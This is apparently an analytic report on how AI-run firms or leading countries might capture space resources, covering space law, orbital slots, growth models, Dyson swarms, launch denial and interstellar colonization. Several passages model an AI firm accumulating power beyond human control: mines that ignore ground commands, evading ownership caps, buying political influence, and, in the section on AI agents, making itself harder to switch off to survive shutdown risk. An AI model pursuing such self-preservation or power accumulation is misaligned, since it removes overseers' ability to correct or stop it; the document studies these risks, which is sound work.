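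The draft may also leave out much of what an AI-run economy might want. Bracketed wording that members have not yet agreed on would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy from the definition of space resources. Russia's submission would also leave solar energy out of the group's work, on the grounds that the necessary rules either already exist or aren't needed. As a result, governments are hardly discussing who may collect the sunlight that misses the Earth.

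### Authorising and supervising an AI-run mine

If the mining firm from the first section registers in Delaware and launches from Florida, the United States must authorise and supervise it. American agencies license launches and radio transmissions, but none has clear authority over mining in space. *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), an April bulletin from the law firm Akin, lists an updated proposal from the Office of Space Commerce for authorising such "novel" activities.

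The treaty does not explain what continual supervision involves. A government can order the operator of an ordinary satellite to change its course, and the operator sends the command. If an AI-run mine took no commands from the ground, as is planned for AstroForge's Autonomy-1 mission, its government could demand reports and fine the company but could not stop the machines. A strict government might refuse to authorise a mine without a working off switch, but the treaty does not clearly require one, and a firm that disliked the condition could incorporate in another country.

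The treaty is also hard to apply to machines built in space by other machines. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over an object "launched into outer space", and Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by objects it launches and their component parts. A digger made on an asteroid from local iron was never launched. The home state of the firm that made it would still be responsible for the firm's activities under Article VI, but it would have a weaker basis for controlling the digger, and a victim would find it harder to show that any state was liable for damage the digger caused. Freeland and Ahmed list the registration of objects built in space from local materials as a possible future topic.

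It is unclear how Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would apply to an AI with no owner. The article covers "national activities", a term that is easy enough to apply to a Delaware company. If software with no traceable owner hired a launch company through intermediaries to set up a mine in space, the launching state would be liable for damage done by the original spacecraft, but no state would clearly be responsible for supervising the mine.

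The firm's property rights depend on which reading a court accepts. Under the American reading, it owns the ore it has removed and whatever it builds from that ore, but not the ground. Under the Russian reading, it does not own the ore. Yet Article VIII protects the ownership of objects constructed on a celestial body, which suggests that a firm could own a digger even if it never owned the iron in it. A lawyer for Russia could answer that Article VIII only preserves existing ownership and does not create it. If a court rejected that argument, a firm could avoid the Russian objection by turning its ore into machines as quickly as possible, which a fast-growing AI-run firm would want to do anyway.

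### Holding a site without claiming it

A firm that may own ore but not land could still try to keep everyone else off the land, but several parts of the treaty make this harder. Other states have free access to all areas of the asteroid. Their representatives may visit the firm's installations after reasonable notice, though only on a basis of reciprocity, so a country with no station of its own may have little to offer in return. The ban on appropriation "by means of use or occupation" also suggests that a state cannot acquire territory through a company's presence any more than it can by claiming it.

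But Article IX requires states to show due regard for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference. In practice, this protects whoever is already there. A second miner whose landing would throw grit into the first miner's machinery must at least talk to the first miner's government, while the first miner has no similar duty to firms that have not yet made plans. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, For All Moonkind, a group that wants to protect historic landing sites, said free access and due regard are "in tension" as lunar traffic grows.

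Supporters of the Artemis Accords would manage this tension with safety zones, temporary areas in which others are expected to co-ordinate with the operator. A zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover a small part of the Moon, but it would contain the whole of a 500-metre asteroid for as long as the mining lasted. In *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8*, a 2025 speech to the UN subcommittee, Russia objected to safety zones because it sees them as a way for states to give mining sites a special legal status. The UN draft includes temporary zones only among the provisions on which there is no common understanding.

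Mei, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, suggests judging private mining by a standard of non-exclusive use, which would allow a firm to dig as long as others could use the place too. The standard suits a large ice deposit but is hard to apply to an object so small that one mine covers it. The article *Resource extraction in outer space* discusses a 2023 NASA contract under which the company TransAstra is to build an inflatable device, in effect a bag, that can "envelop a noncooperative object". The article compares this with the right of capture in mining law. A firm that bagged a small asteroid could argue that it had extracted a resource, but its rivals could argue just as plausibly that it had occupied a celestial body.

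One provision in the UN draft, not yet agreed, would address this by asking states to avoid depleting the resources of an area or destroying the celestial body that contains them. Without such a rule, a firm that consumed an entire asteroid would also escape some of its duties, because the rights of access and inspection apply to places and installations on celestial bodies, and machines floating where an asteroid used to be are arguably not on one.

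### Orbits and radio frequencies

Satellite operators have worked under a ban on ownership for decades. An operator applies through its government to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to use certain frequencies from certain orbits. It must start using them within seven years to keep its protection from interference, so a government cannot reserve a position indefinitely without using it.

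In its submission, Russia praises the ITU's treatment of the geostationary orbit, a ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one point on the Earth. The ITU reserves some capacity there for every country in certain frequency bands, whether or not the country can launch anything yet. It has no comparable reserve for low orbits, where operators can put up thousands of satellites. Russia complains that these constellations are beginning to obstruct other countries' free access.

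The Space Review estimates that Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, accounts for 55 to 60 per cent of all active satellites. SpaceX reached that share without owning any part of space. Its example shows that one firm, by moving faster than others, can come to occupy most of a resource that is free for everyone to use. This is not yet capture in the sense of lasting control, because satellites wear out and their operator must keep replacing them.

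In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, running on sunlight and linked mainly by laser. In the main commercial bands, the ITU's rules require an operator to have a tenth of a constellation in place within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all of it within 14, or to accept a smaller one. Under these rules, a million-satellite plan would need 100,000 satellites in place within nine years. The deadlines discourage empty claims, but they also favour an operator that can build very quickly, as an AI-run manufacturer might. A constellation that communicated almost entirely by laser would need few radio frequencies, so the ITU, which regulates radio, would have little influence over how much room it took up.

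### The deep seabed

The rules for the seabed beyond national waters are stricter. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are common heritage, and a company can mine them only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state as its sponsor. Once it has lawfully raised the minerals, it can own and sell them, as the American reading allows for minerals mined in space.

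It also limits how much the first arrivals can take. A company from a rich country that wants to mine metallic nodules must generally propose a site large enough for two mines. The Authority chooses one half and reserves it for developing countries or for a mining enterprise of its own. No state may sponsor nodule mines covering more than 2 per cent of the unreserved seabed. This limit avoids one weakness of the caps on AI-run firms in the previous section, because an AI that split itself into a hundred companies under one sponsor would still have only that sponsor's 2 per cent. It could get round the limit by persuading more governments to sponsor it.

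The United States never joined the convention, and an executive order in April 2025 promoted American seabed mining outside it. In *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2026) see such attempts as a sign that better extraction technology is making the deep sea a new area of conflict over property. They expect the same in space, where the treaty is in tension with national laws that recognise ownership of extracted resources.

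### Why the rules arrive after the taking

The economists Beraja and Yuchtman think this happens often with resources that have just become usable. Defining rights in something that nobody can use is rarely worth the trouble. When an invention makes the resource valuable, the inventor can pay whoever might have a claim to it, or take it and hope that a court or legislature will approve later.

Radio in the United States followed this course. By the early 1920s thousands of stations were broadcasting on whatever frequencies they liked and interfering with each other. In 1926 an Illinois court protected a station because it had used its frequency first. A year later Congress replaced that approach with federal licences, but the regulator gave them to existing broadcasters for free. Ninety years later, the government paid television stations $10.05 billion to give back some of their frequencies.

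An oil field can extend beneath several farms. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court compared oil and gas to wild animals and held that they belong to whoever brings them up through a well on their own land, even if they came from under a neighbour's. This rule of capture gave every landowner above a field a reason to drill fast.

First takers do not always keep what they take. In the 1880s, electric companies in New York strung wires above the streets without any clear right to the space. After a court ruling in 1889, the city cut down thousands of feet of them. New resources do not always cause disputes, either. Solar panels caused none over sunlight because there was plenty for everyone. DuPont learned to make plastics from refinery waste that had no market price, but the waste clearly belonged to the oil companies, so DuPont had to pay for it and in 1981 bought one of them, Conoco. By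 contrast, an asteroid mining firm that wanted to pay for its ore would struggle to find anyone entitled to sell it.

Their model turns the choice between paying and taking into a calculation. A taker uses the resource freely until a rival claimant notices and starts a dispute, which happens at an average rate *δ* per year. The taker wins with probability *θ*. If it loses, it hands over the resource and pays damages equal to a fraction *ν* of its value. With a constant price and a discount rate *r*, taking is worth the following share of the resource's full value:

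1 − (1 − *θ*)(1 + *ν*) × *δ* / (*r* + *δ*)

If the result is positive, taking the resource is more profitable than buying it at the market price. The example below uses invented numbers, with a discount rate of 5 per cent and damages of half the resource's value.

| Average wait before a dispute | 30% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5% | 25% |
| 5 years | 16% | 40% |
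| 20 years | 47.5% | 62.5% |

A taker that will probably lose would rather buy if it expects an immediate challenge, but a delay of a few years is enough to make taking worthwhile. Delays could be long on an asteroid that no other government can easily visit. The model also leaves out any growth in the taker's strength during the wait. An AI-run firm that kept multiplying its machines could become strong enough to ignore the outcome of the dispute.

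To see whether such disputes are common, Beraja and Yuchtman searched ten leading American law reviews for articles about the appropriation of particular resources. Articles on land, minerals and oil dominate the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Articles on spectrum and airspace become prominent later in the twentieth century, and articles on data do so from the 1990s onward. This pattern fits their account, but counting articles about conflicts cannot show how many new resources came into use without conflict.

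They also estimate how much takers gain. Targeted advertisements sell for about 50 per cent more than others and make up 74 per cent of all online advertisements, so users' data accounts for roughly 27 per cent of advertising revenue. If companies keep 40 per cent of revenue as profit, about two thirds of that profit comes from data they did not buy. By a similar calculation, about two thirds of American broadcasters' earnings come from frequencies they got for free. These figures are rough, but they make it plausible that companies enter such industries partly for what they can take.

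In the model, the hope of keeping a new resource can sustain economic growth even when inventors earn no monopoly profits from their products. When they do earn ordinary monopoly profits, the model's best policy is to let the taker win every time. Beraja and Yuchtman warn against treating this as a general case for unlimited taking, because lawsuits are costly and other people often produced the resource, as writers produced the text used to train language models. The second objection doesn't apply to asteroids, which nobody produced, but the model also assumes that undiscovered resources never run out, so one inventor's success leaves just as much for the next. The solar system has a limited number of asteroids, and a rule that rewards each taker generously could leave most of them with whoever started first.

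Takers can also improve their chances of keeping what they take. Beraja and Yuchtman describe companies that lobby for favourable rules, or build products that consumers and governments come to depend on, so that officials become reluctant to rule against them. Officials would be similarly reluctant to rule against an AI-run firm that supplied their government with much of its metal or computing power. The firm could also spend the proceeds of its first asteroids on influence that helped it keep later ones.

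## How a temporary lead becomes a permanent share of the solar system

An AI-run firm with 1 per cent of the world's capital (its machines, buildings and other productive assets) would be very rich, but it could not dictate what everyone else did. To get into that position, it would have to grow faster than everyone else for long enough. If the firm's capital grows at a rate *g*₁ and everyone else's at *g*₂, then over *t* years the ratio between the two holdings changes by a factor of

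e^((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*)

For the firm's share to rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, its size relative to everyone else's must increase 9,801-fold, from 1:99 to 99:1. With continuous compounding, this takes about 184 years if the firm grows at 10 per cent a year and everyone else at 5 per cent, and about 20 years if the firm grows at 50 per cent.

Everyone else can keep getting richer too, but the firm's share rises only while the firm grows faster than they do. If it grew five percentage points faster for only 20 years and then slowed to everyone else's rate, its share would stop at 2.7 per cent.

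A temporary lead in ordinary growth therefore changes little by itself. Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world describes two ways such a lead could matter more. Growth might speed up as an economy gets larger, or the leader might use its lead to take resources that nobody owns.

### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. Forethought expects this to change once AI can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do (AGI) and robots can do the physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, whose output would go toward building still more. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate would itself rise as the economy got larger.

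World output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes this to labour, capital and technology all increasing as output rose. Labour stopped increasing with output when richer societies began to have fewer children, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI workers could make labour increase with output again, but Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

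The essay's model of accelerating growth is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the world consists of two economies that don't trade, one producing 60 units a year and the other 40. If *k* is 0.001, they start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent.

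| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy passes 99 per cent about a month after the last row. By then it has grown to 196 times its original size and is doubling about every two weeks. A different value of *k* would change the dates but not the 196-fold growth needed to reach 99 per cent.

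The formula gives infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches a limit. Most of the divergence comes at the very end of that period. If growth stopped accelerating in year 10, the larger economy would have gained only nine percentage points. Forethought thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, for physical infrastructure as well as for AI.

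### Trade, supply chains and copying

The two economies in the example don't trade, but real countries do. Forethought accepts that this makes the trading bloc the unit that matters, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

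Forethought considers this possible for whichever country leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot grow eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

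But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. An abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of output would still have more than half afterwards. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it on course to outgrow the others. An economy that doubles every year or every week would also soon make up the loss.

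How soon the larger economy recovers from a break in trade depends on when the break comes. In the 60/40 example, if growth slows in line with the loss of output, the larger economy needs 33 years to recover from losing two thirds of its output at the start. The same loss takes just over three years to recover from if it comes in year 15, and four months if it comes in year 16.5. A leader would therefore do better to keep trading until growth was already very fast, which would give its partners many years to learn from it.

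Forethought is most convinced by the objection about copying. A country at the technological frontier has to make discoveries, while countries behind it can copy them. Copying helped China and Japan catch up in the twentieth century. AI may make it even easier, because developers can train their models on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and a buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works.

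The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. An American firm with a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, would still need factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. It could make a great deal of money by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany, which could tax the factories. The American government would have to give up a lot of revenue to prevent such deals.

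Forethought concludes that a country would need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a small group might make that effort after a coup, or the United States and its allies might do so by extending their export controls on AI chips.

Critics of this conclusion think copying may be too slow to matter. If AI made a leader's technology advance at 100 times the normal speed, a lead of six months would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers who took apart one of the leader's robots to copy it would still work at human speed, so their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. But the followers would probably have AI too, perhaps only slightly worse than the leader's, which would speed up their copying. The disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI would be during the few months or years when growth is fastest. If the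 leader sells access to its best systems, as competing companies usually would, the followers' AI could be almost as good as the leader's.

The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought answers that the members might accept the risk, share an ideology that no later faction could match, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

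### A company that doubles nine times

Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which it thinks unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first gain a monopoly on the best AI, for example by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's computing power. It would still own only a small part of the world's physical capital, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion.

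Since the company could not afford to buy the rest, it would have to build machines that built more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The company would need to have more physical capital than everyone else by the time a competitor caught up in AI, which is assumed to take months or a few years.

Forethought originally thought this probably wouldn't happen, because it expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years. According to a later note in the essay, though, faster doubling is more plausible because we should assume the company has the much better AI that would exist after AI had rapidly improved its own software.

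A company would be easier to co-ordinate than a country, and it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But it would have no army, and it would need to persuade a government to let it become an industrial power whose factories could switch to making weapons. The essay assumes that people run the company. The same considerations would apply to an AI-run firm, but it would probably have more trouble persuading a government.

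### Taking resources that nobody owns

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not keep its lead. Technology probably has limits, and a leader that reached them would stop advancing while others caught up. In Forethought's second argument, the leader keeps its lead by using its temporary advantage to take unclaimed resources, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth.

Suppose better technology gives one country 90 per cent of world output, but its share will fall back to 25 per cent once others have copied the technology. Suppose also that the solar system's resources are worth 10,000 times everything on Earth. If every country takes space resources in proportion to its output while the lead lasts, the leader gets 90 per cent of them. Others later catch up on Earth, but the leader still holds about 90 per cent of all resources, because Earth is such a small part of the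 total. If the countries instead divide space after the others have caught up, the leader gets 25 per cent.

If countries take space in proportion to their output, the leader's 90 per cent share of output becomes a permanent 90 per cent share of space. Other countries can catch up in technology by copying the leader, but copying doesn't give them any of the asteroids it already holds. A smaller lead would become just as permanent, so even countries far from dominating the world would have a reason to hurry.

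A race in which the winner takes nearly everything would also enlarge the lead. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries might resist if they saw that the leader could later dominate them, though the leader could try to make a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

A head start can produce a lopsided split. If two sides begin at the same time with machines that double every year, and one has 1.5 times as many, they split the available resources 60/40 by the time they reach the limit. If they begin with equal numbers but one starts three years earlier, that side has eight times as many machines once both have started, and ends up with about 89 per cent of the resources.

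Forethought (2026), introducing a November podcast with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, lists some advantages of going first. Good orbital slots are scarce, early arrivals have more chances to improve their designs, and what they build from local material doesn't have to be launched from Earth. The last advantage matters most for growth, because a firm that can build in space no longer depends on rockets to expand, while a newcomer still does.

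### The Sun as the second prize

Some writers on space governance divide the contest for long-run control into three stages. In the first, someone may gain control of the Earth through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where the main prize is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins there either, the contest moves to other stars. These writers expect the first two stages to matter most, partly because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could decide who else had enough of it to leave the solar system.

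A swarm of solar collectors could begin without any plan to capture the Sun. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains why several technology companies want to run AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get stronger and more constant sunlight than on the ground. A mining firm would also need collectors to power its machines, and it could build more collectors from the metal it mined.

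A swarm that grows this way stays small for most of its construction. If it starts with a one-megawatt collector, it must double about 68 times to capture the Sun's whole output. If it doubled every year, it would still be only a thousandth of its full size ten years before completion, about 85 per cent of the way through construction, and half of it would be built in the final year.

Even that thousandth would intercept 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 20 billion times human energy use and 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The 2019 figure for human energy use in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, 18.35 trillion watts, also gives a multiple of about 20 billion. Advocates of the three-stage scheme have put a thousandth of a swarm at 700 million times the Earth's energy, which matches neither comparison. It would be right for human energy use only if the collectors turned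 about 3 per cent of the sunlight into usable power. Correcting the figure does not weaken their argument, because it increases the energy to be gained.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the term "Dyson limit" for the moment when energy demand equals the Sun's total output. After that, an economy can keep growing exponentially only by collecting energy from other stars. The limit matters for capture because a late starter on Earth can usually still grow, but once others have collected all the sunlight, a late starter can gain only if one of them gives up some of it.

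### How fast a swarm could grow

The timetable behind the three-stage scheme comes from *Eternity in six hours*, a 2012 paper on how humanity could spread to other galaxies. It describes taking Mercury apart to make solar collectors, whose energy would power the launch of more material. Dismantling the planet takes about 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material leaves in the last four. The paper covers what humanity as a whole could do, not competition between rivals, so it does not show that the first to start would win.

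The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the machinery would melt. A planet can only lose heat by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature. If all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would settle at about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and the planet's rocks at around 2,000.

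Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers produced as much heat as useful work, and the surface could not go above 4,000 kelvin, supplying that energy would take about 53 years. At 2,000 kelvin, it would take about 850 years. The swarm would grow on schedule for roughly two decades and then slow sharply, just before the years when nearly all of its growth was originally scheduled. A rival a few years behind could catch up while the leader waited for its launchers to cool.

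Asteroids are spread out, so they get rid of heat more easily, but the main belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. If builders turned the whole belt into collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre would have to be about 70 times lighter than in the 2012 plan, equivalent to iron foil less than a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Nobody knows whether such collectors would work. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a much slower project based around Mars, which would take up to fifty years to match human energy use in 2019. The estimates vary too widely to say when a swarm could start to matter, or how many years of lead would be decisive.

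### Catching up and casting shadows

A late starter's costs rise with the leader's growth rate. Suppose a company spends $500 million on its first collectors, and their total area grows eightyfold in four years. A rival who notices only then must spend $40 billion to match it, and may not be able to build and launch that much equipment at once. If the area only doubled each year, catching up after the same delay would cost $8 billion, which many governments and large companies could afford.

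It is unclear why a capable rival would wait four years. If everyone with the technology understands that a one-year delay could be decisive, they will all try to start at the same time, as in Haddock's race for the empty plot. The leader could gain time if others mistook its swarm for an ordinary mine with solar panels. But the machinery needed to start a swarm is far beyond anything that exists today, and developing it would probably take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

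Even a rival who started on time could lose its sunlight, because anyone who builds collectors closer to the Sun can block the light to those further out. Moving inwards also saves material, since a complete swarm at half the distance from the Sun needs only a quarter of the area. Competitors would therefore have reason to keep building inside each other's orbits until their equipment could no longer stand the heat. Whoever had the most heat-resistant design would win, even if someone else had started earlier.

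This could make sharing the Sun unstable without an agreement. The Outer Space Treaty's rules on due regard and harmful interference might apply if one operator shaded another, but nobody has tested them on sunlight. The owners of a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would also control how much sunlight reached the Earth, though they would need to give up only a tiny fraction of their energy to allow normal daylight.

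Another objection is that the contest might be over before anyone builds a swarm. In the 60/40 example, the larger economy needed to grow 196-fold to reach 99 per cent. The sunlight reaching the Earth might support that much growth. Space would then add little to the leader's power over others, although it would still stop them from catching up later.

A weaker country or company might respond by moving most of its resources into space early, while the leader concentrated on the Earth. It could end up with far more energy than the leader if the leader left it alone for long enough. That is a large assumption, because a leader that could see the swarm growing would have good reason to interfere. A swarm's owner would also have to replace equipment damaged by radiation and send power and instructions across very large distances, so even the winner might not control the Sun's energy permanently.

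### Whether the leader could shut others out

A first mover that could stop others from leaving the Earth would not need to win a race. Launch capacity is already very unevenly spread. Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026) reports that SpaceX carried 81 per cent of the world's payload to orbit in 2025, or 2,330 tonnes out of 2,867. Wall's *Launch monster* (June 2026) reports that the company had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined. Forethought's November podcast discusses why the United States could have around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, is in regular use.

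With this share, the company and its government could try to shut others out without force, by refusing to sell them launches. This would work best against a small firm or an AI agent with no rocket of its own. China and Russia have their own rockets, so shutting them out would require a way to stop those rockets.

Accidental collisions between satellites could ruin the most useful orbits, but the debris would probably not trap anyone on Earth. A spacecraft on its way to an asteroid would pass through the debris in minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years. Collisions could produce fragments that cause further collisions, and Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds such a runaway process plausible if launches increase greatly and operators don't get better at avoiding and removing debris.

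Someone could also create debris on purpose after getting their own machines safely into space. Forethought is somewhat more worried about this, since those machines could expand while everyone else was stuck on Earth. But Forethought's summary of the work, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, concludes that deliberate debris would make launches impractical only under the very worst assumptions. Better shielding could protect spacecraft without adding too much weight, and other countries would have time to notice and respond.

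The attacker would also destroy its own satellites and unite most of the world against it. If it were strong enough to survive that, it could probably have dominated the Earth directly. Forethought recommends inspecting payloads and agreeing to ban the deliberate creation of debris. These precautions seem easy enough to be worthwhile even if debris poses little danger to launches, because it poses a significant danger to satellites.

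Weapons in orbit might be more selective. Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence, would include interceptors in space that strike missiles soon after launch. In principle, similar weapons could strike a rival's rockets. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude that space-based interceptors would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily get round them.

Their report is about defending against missiles, which a country can hide or fire in large numbers. A heavy rocket on a known launch pad is an easier target, so their conclusion does not rule out a blockade. But a blockade would have to last for years, against countries with nuclear weapons. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers from the ground or attacking the leader's launch sites, as the podcast published by Forethought discusses. Parrack expects the United States to build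 the capability to break nuclear deterrence through dominance in space, but to hold back from using it. If the same weapons could stop a rival's rockets, other countries' access to space would depend on similar restraint.

### When the accumulator is an AI agent

These arguments were mostly about countries, or companies run by people. An AI agent could differ from them in ways that affect the arithmetic, starting with how much it consumes. A holder's capital grows at its rate of return multiplied by the share of its income that it reinvests. If everyone earns 10 per cent but people spend half their income, their capital grows by 5 per cent a year. If an agent reinvested everything after paying for its computing power and repairs, its capital would grow by 10 per cent. This is the 184-year example, and it does not require the agent to invest better than anyone else.

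A person or a foundation could also reinvest everything, but people die, heirs divide fortunes, and charities spend money on their causes. An AI agent might have no such reasons to stop reinvesting, although its owners could still take dividends. If they took half of its income, the gap in growth rates would disappear.

An agent may also be more patient than a government. Few governments would accept a loss that took 33 years to recover from, even if they would dominate the world afterwards. An agent with no lifespan and no elections to face might. But patience only helps an agent that expects to survive. If it faced a 1 per cent chance each year of being permanently switched off, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting the 184 years. At 5 per cent a year, it would have about one chance in 12,600 of lasting that long, but about a 35 per cent chance of completing the 20-year route.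 Agents at risk of shutdown would therefore have reason to prefer faster growth, or to spend some of their wealth on making themselves harder to switch off.

When a mining company doubles its equipment, it must find and train people to run it, which slows its growth. An AI-run firm can instead copy the software it already uses, but it still has to build the equipment and the chips, so copying helps only where skilled labour is the bottleneck. Copying can also work against the leader, because a rival who steals the software gains its skills immediately. An AI-run firm's lead might rest mainly on files, whereas a country's lead rests partly on things that are hard to steal, such as experienced workers and working factories.

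For now the greatest difference is that an AI agent depends on other people's chips, electricity and rockets, and runs on computers that somebody else can usually switch off. The objection that no country is self-sufficient applies even more strongly to an AI-run firm. An asteroid mine could probably make its own metal parts long before it could make advanced processors, which need supplies from specialised companies in many countries. Those companies, or the governments that regulate them, could stop the firm's growth by cutting off supplies, even if they could no longer reach its machines. They would lose that power once the firm could make processors in space, or if it got them from a supplier who did not care what it was building.

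## How competition for other stars could decide who holds them

The Sun is one of billions of stars in our galaxy, so a firm that captured all of the Sun's light would still leave almost everything else in the galaxy unowned. To take other stars, an AI-run firm would probably send self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Each trip would take years at least, so no court or government could follow quickly. The stars might go to whoever travelled fastest, started with the most resources or left first. Whether the first holders kept their stars would depend on how hard it was for others to take them.

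### Hanson's model of the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses an economic model to argue that speed would matter most, at least at the outer edge of settlement. In the model, colonists spread in a wave, landing at a star, building up resources there and launching probes to stars further out. The colonists could be people, aliens or machines.

Hanson's most important assumption is that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever arrives first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce another rule against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. This is the rule of first possession, without a court to enforce it. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that stars are alike and evenly spread, and that a probe can attempt only one landing. Colonists are assumed to want different things, their colonies to act independently, and the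 wave of colonization to have lasted long enough that only the fastest colonists remain at its leading edge. The model leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend a star.

The expected number of probes that a colony delivers to the next stars is

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C*(*v*, *h*) × *A*(*b*(*v*, *h*)*x*))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Distance each probe flies |
| *T* | Time from one generation's landing to the next generation's landing |
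| *v*, *h* | Speed of a probe, and its hardness, or ability to survive the trip |
| *T* − *x*/*v* | Time the colony spends at its star before launching |
| *R* | Resources the colony has by then, after paying for its launch site |
| *C* | Cost of each probe |
| *b* | How quickly probes fail along the way, given their speed and hardness |
| *A* | Number of probes the colony must launch for one to survive on average |

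Dividing *R* by *C* gives the number of probes the colony can afford, and dividing that by *A* gives the number that survive.

If each generation of colonists travels a distance *x* and takes a time *T*, the line advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Hanson argues that colonists at the leading edge must have the highest *x*/*T* that keeps *G*, the average number of new stars settled from each star, at 1 or more. If *G* were below 1, each generation would be smaller than the last and the line would die out. If *G* were above 1, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further. This would lower their *G*, but they would still replace themselves and would pull ahead of everyone else. Competition therefore pushes *G* down to 1, so on average only one of the probes launched from a star survives to settle another.

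Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony starts with enough resources for one probe, and that its resources grow tenfold every 30 years. Its probes fly at half the speed of light, so they take 60 years to reach stars 30 light-years away. In every 10 light-years, nine out of ten of the probes still working fail, so one in 1,000 survives the trip.

| Wait at each star | Probes launched | Survivors on average (*G*) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
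|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 100 | 0.1 | 120 | 25% |
| 90 years | 1,000 | 1 | 150 | 20% |
| 120 years | 10,000 | 10 | 180 | 17% |

Colonists who wait 120 years settle ten new stars from each old one, but they advance 300 light-years in 1,800 years, while those who wait 90 years advance 360. Colonists who wait only 60 years would advance faster still, but their numbers would fall by nine tenths in each generation.

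Frontier colonists would also pay a great deal for tougher probes. If a better design halved the failure rate per light-year, about one probe in 32 would survive the same trip instead of one in 1,000. A colony could then launch 32 probes instead of 1,000, so it would be willing to pay about 32 times as much for each.

Hanson also finds that, if the risk per light-year is constant, frontier colonists do not launch until growth at their star starts to slow. Before then, an extra year of growth is worth more to them than a year's head start. If the first settlers from Earth followed the same strategy, they would stay as long as economic growth was accelerating, so superexponential growth would delay the race for the stars.

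### Spending nearly everything on expansion

Small differences in how much colonies devote to expansion add up over many generations. In the example, a colony that kept 1 per cent of its resources for other purposes would need about seven more weeks at each star to gather enough for its 1,000 probes. Random differences between trips would hide a delay that short. But after 50,000 light-years, roughly half the width of the galaxy, the colony's descendants would have been delayed 1,667 times and be about 218 years behind. Colonists who kept half their resources would be about 15,000 years behind.

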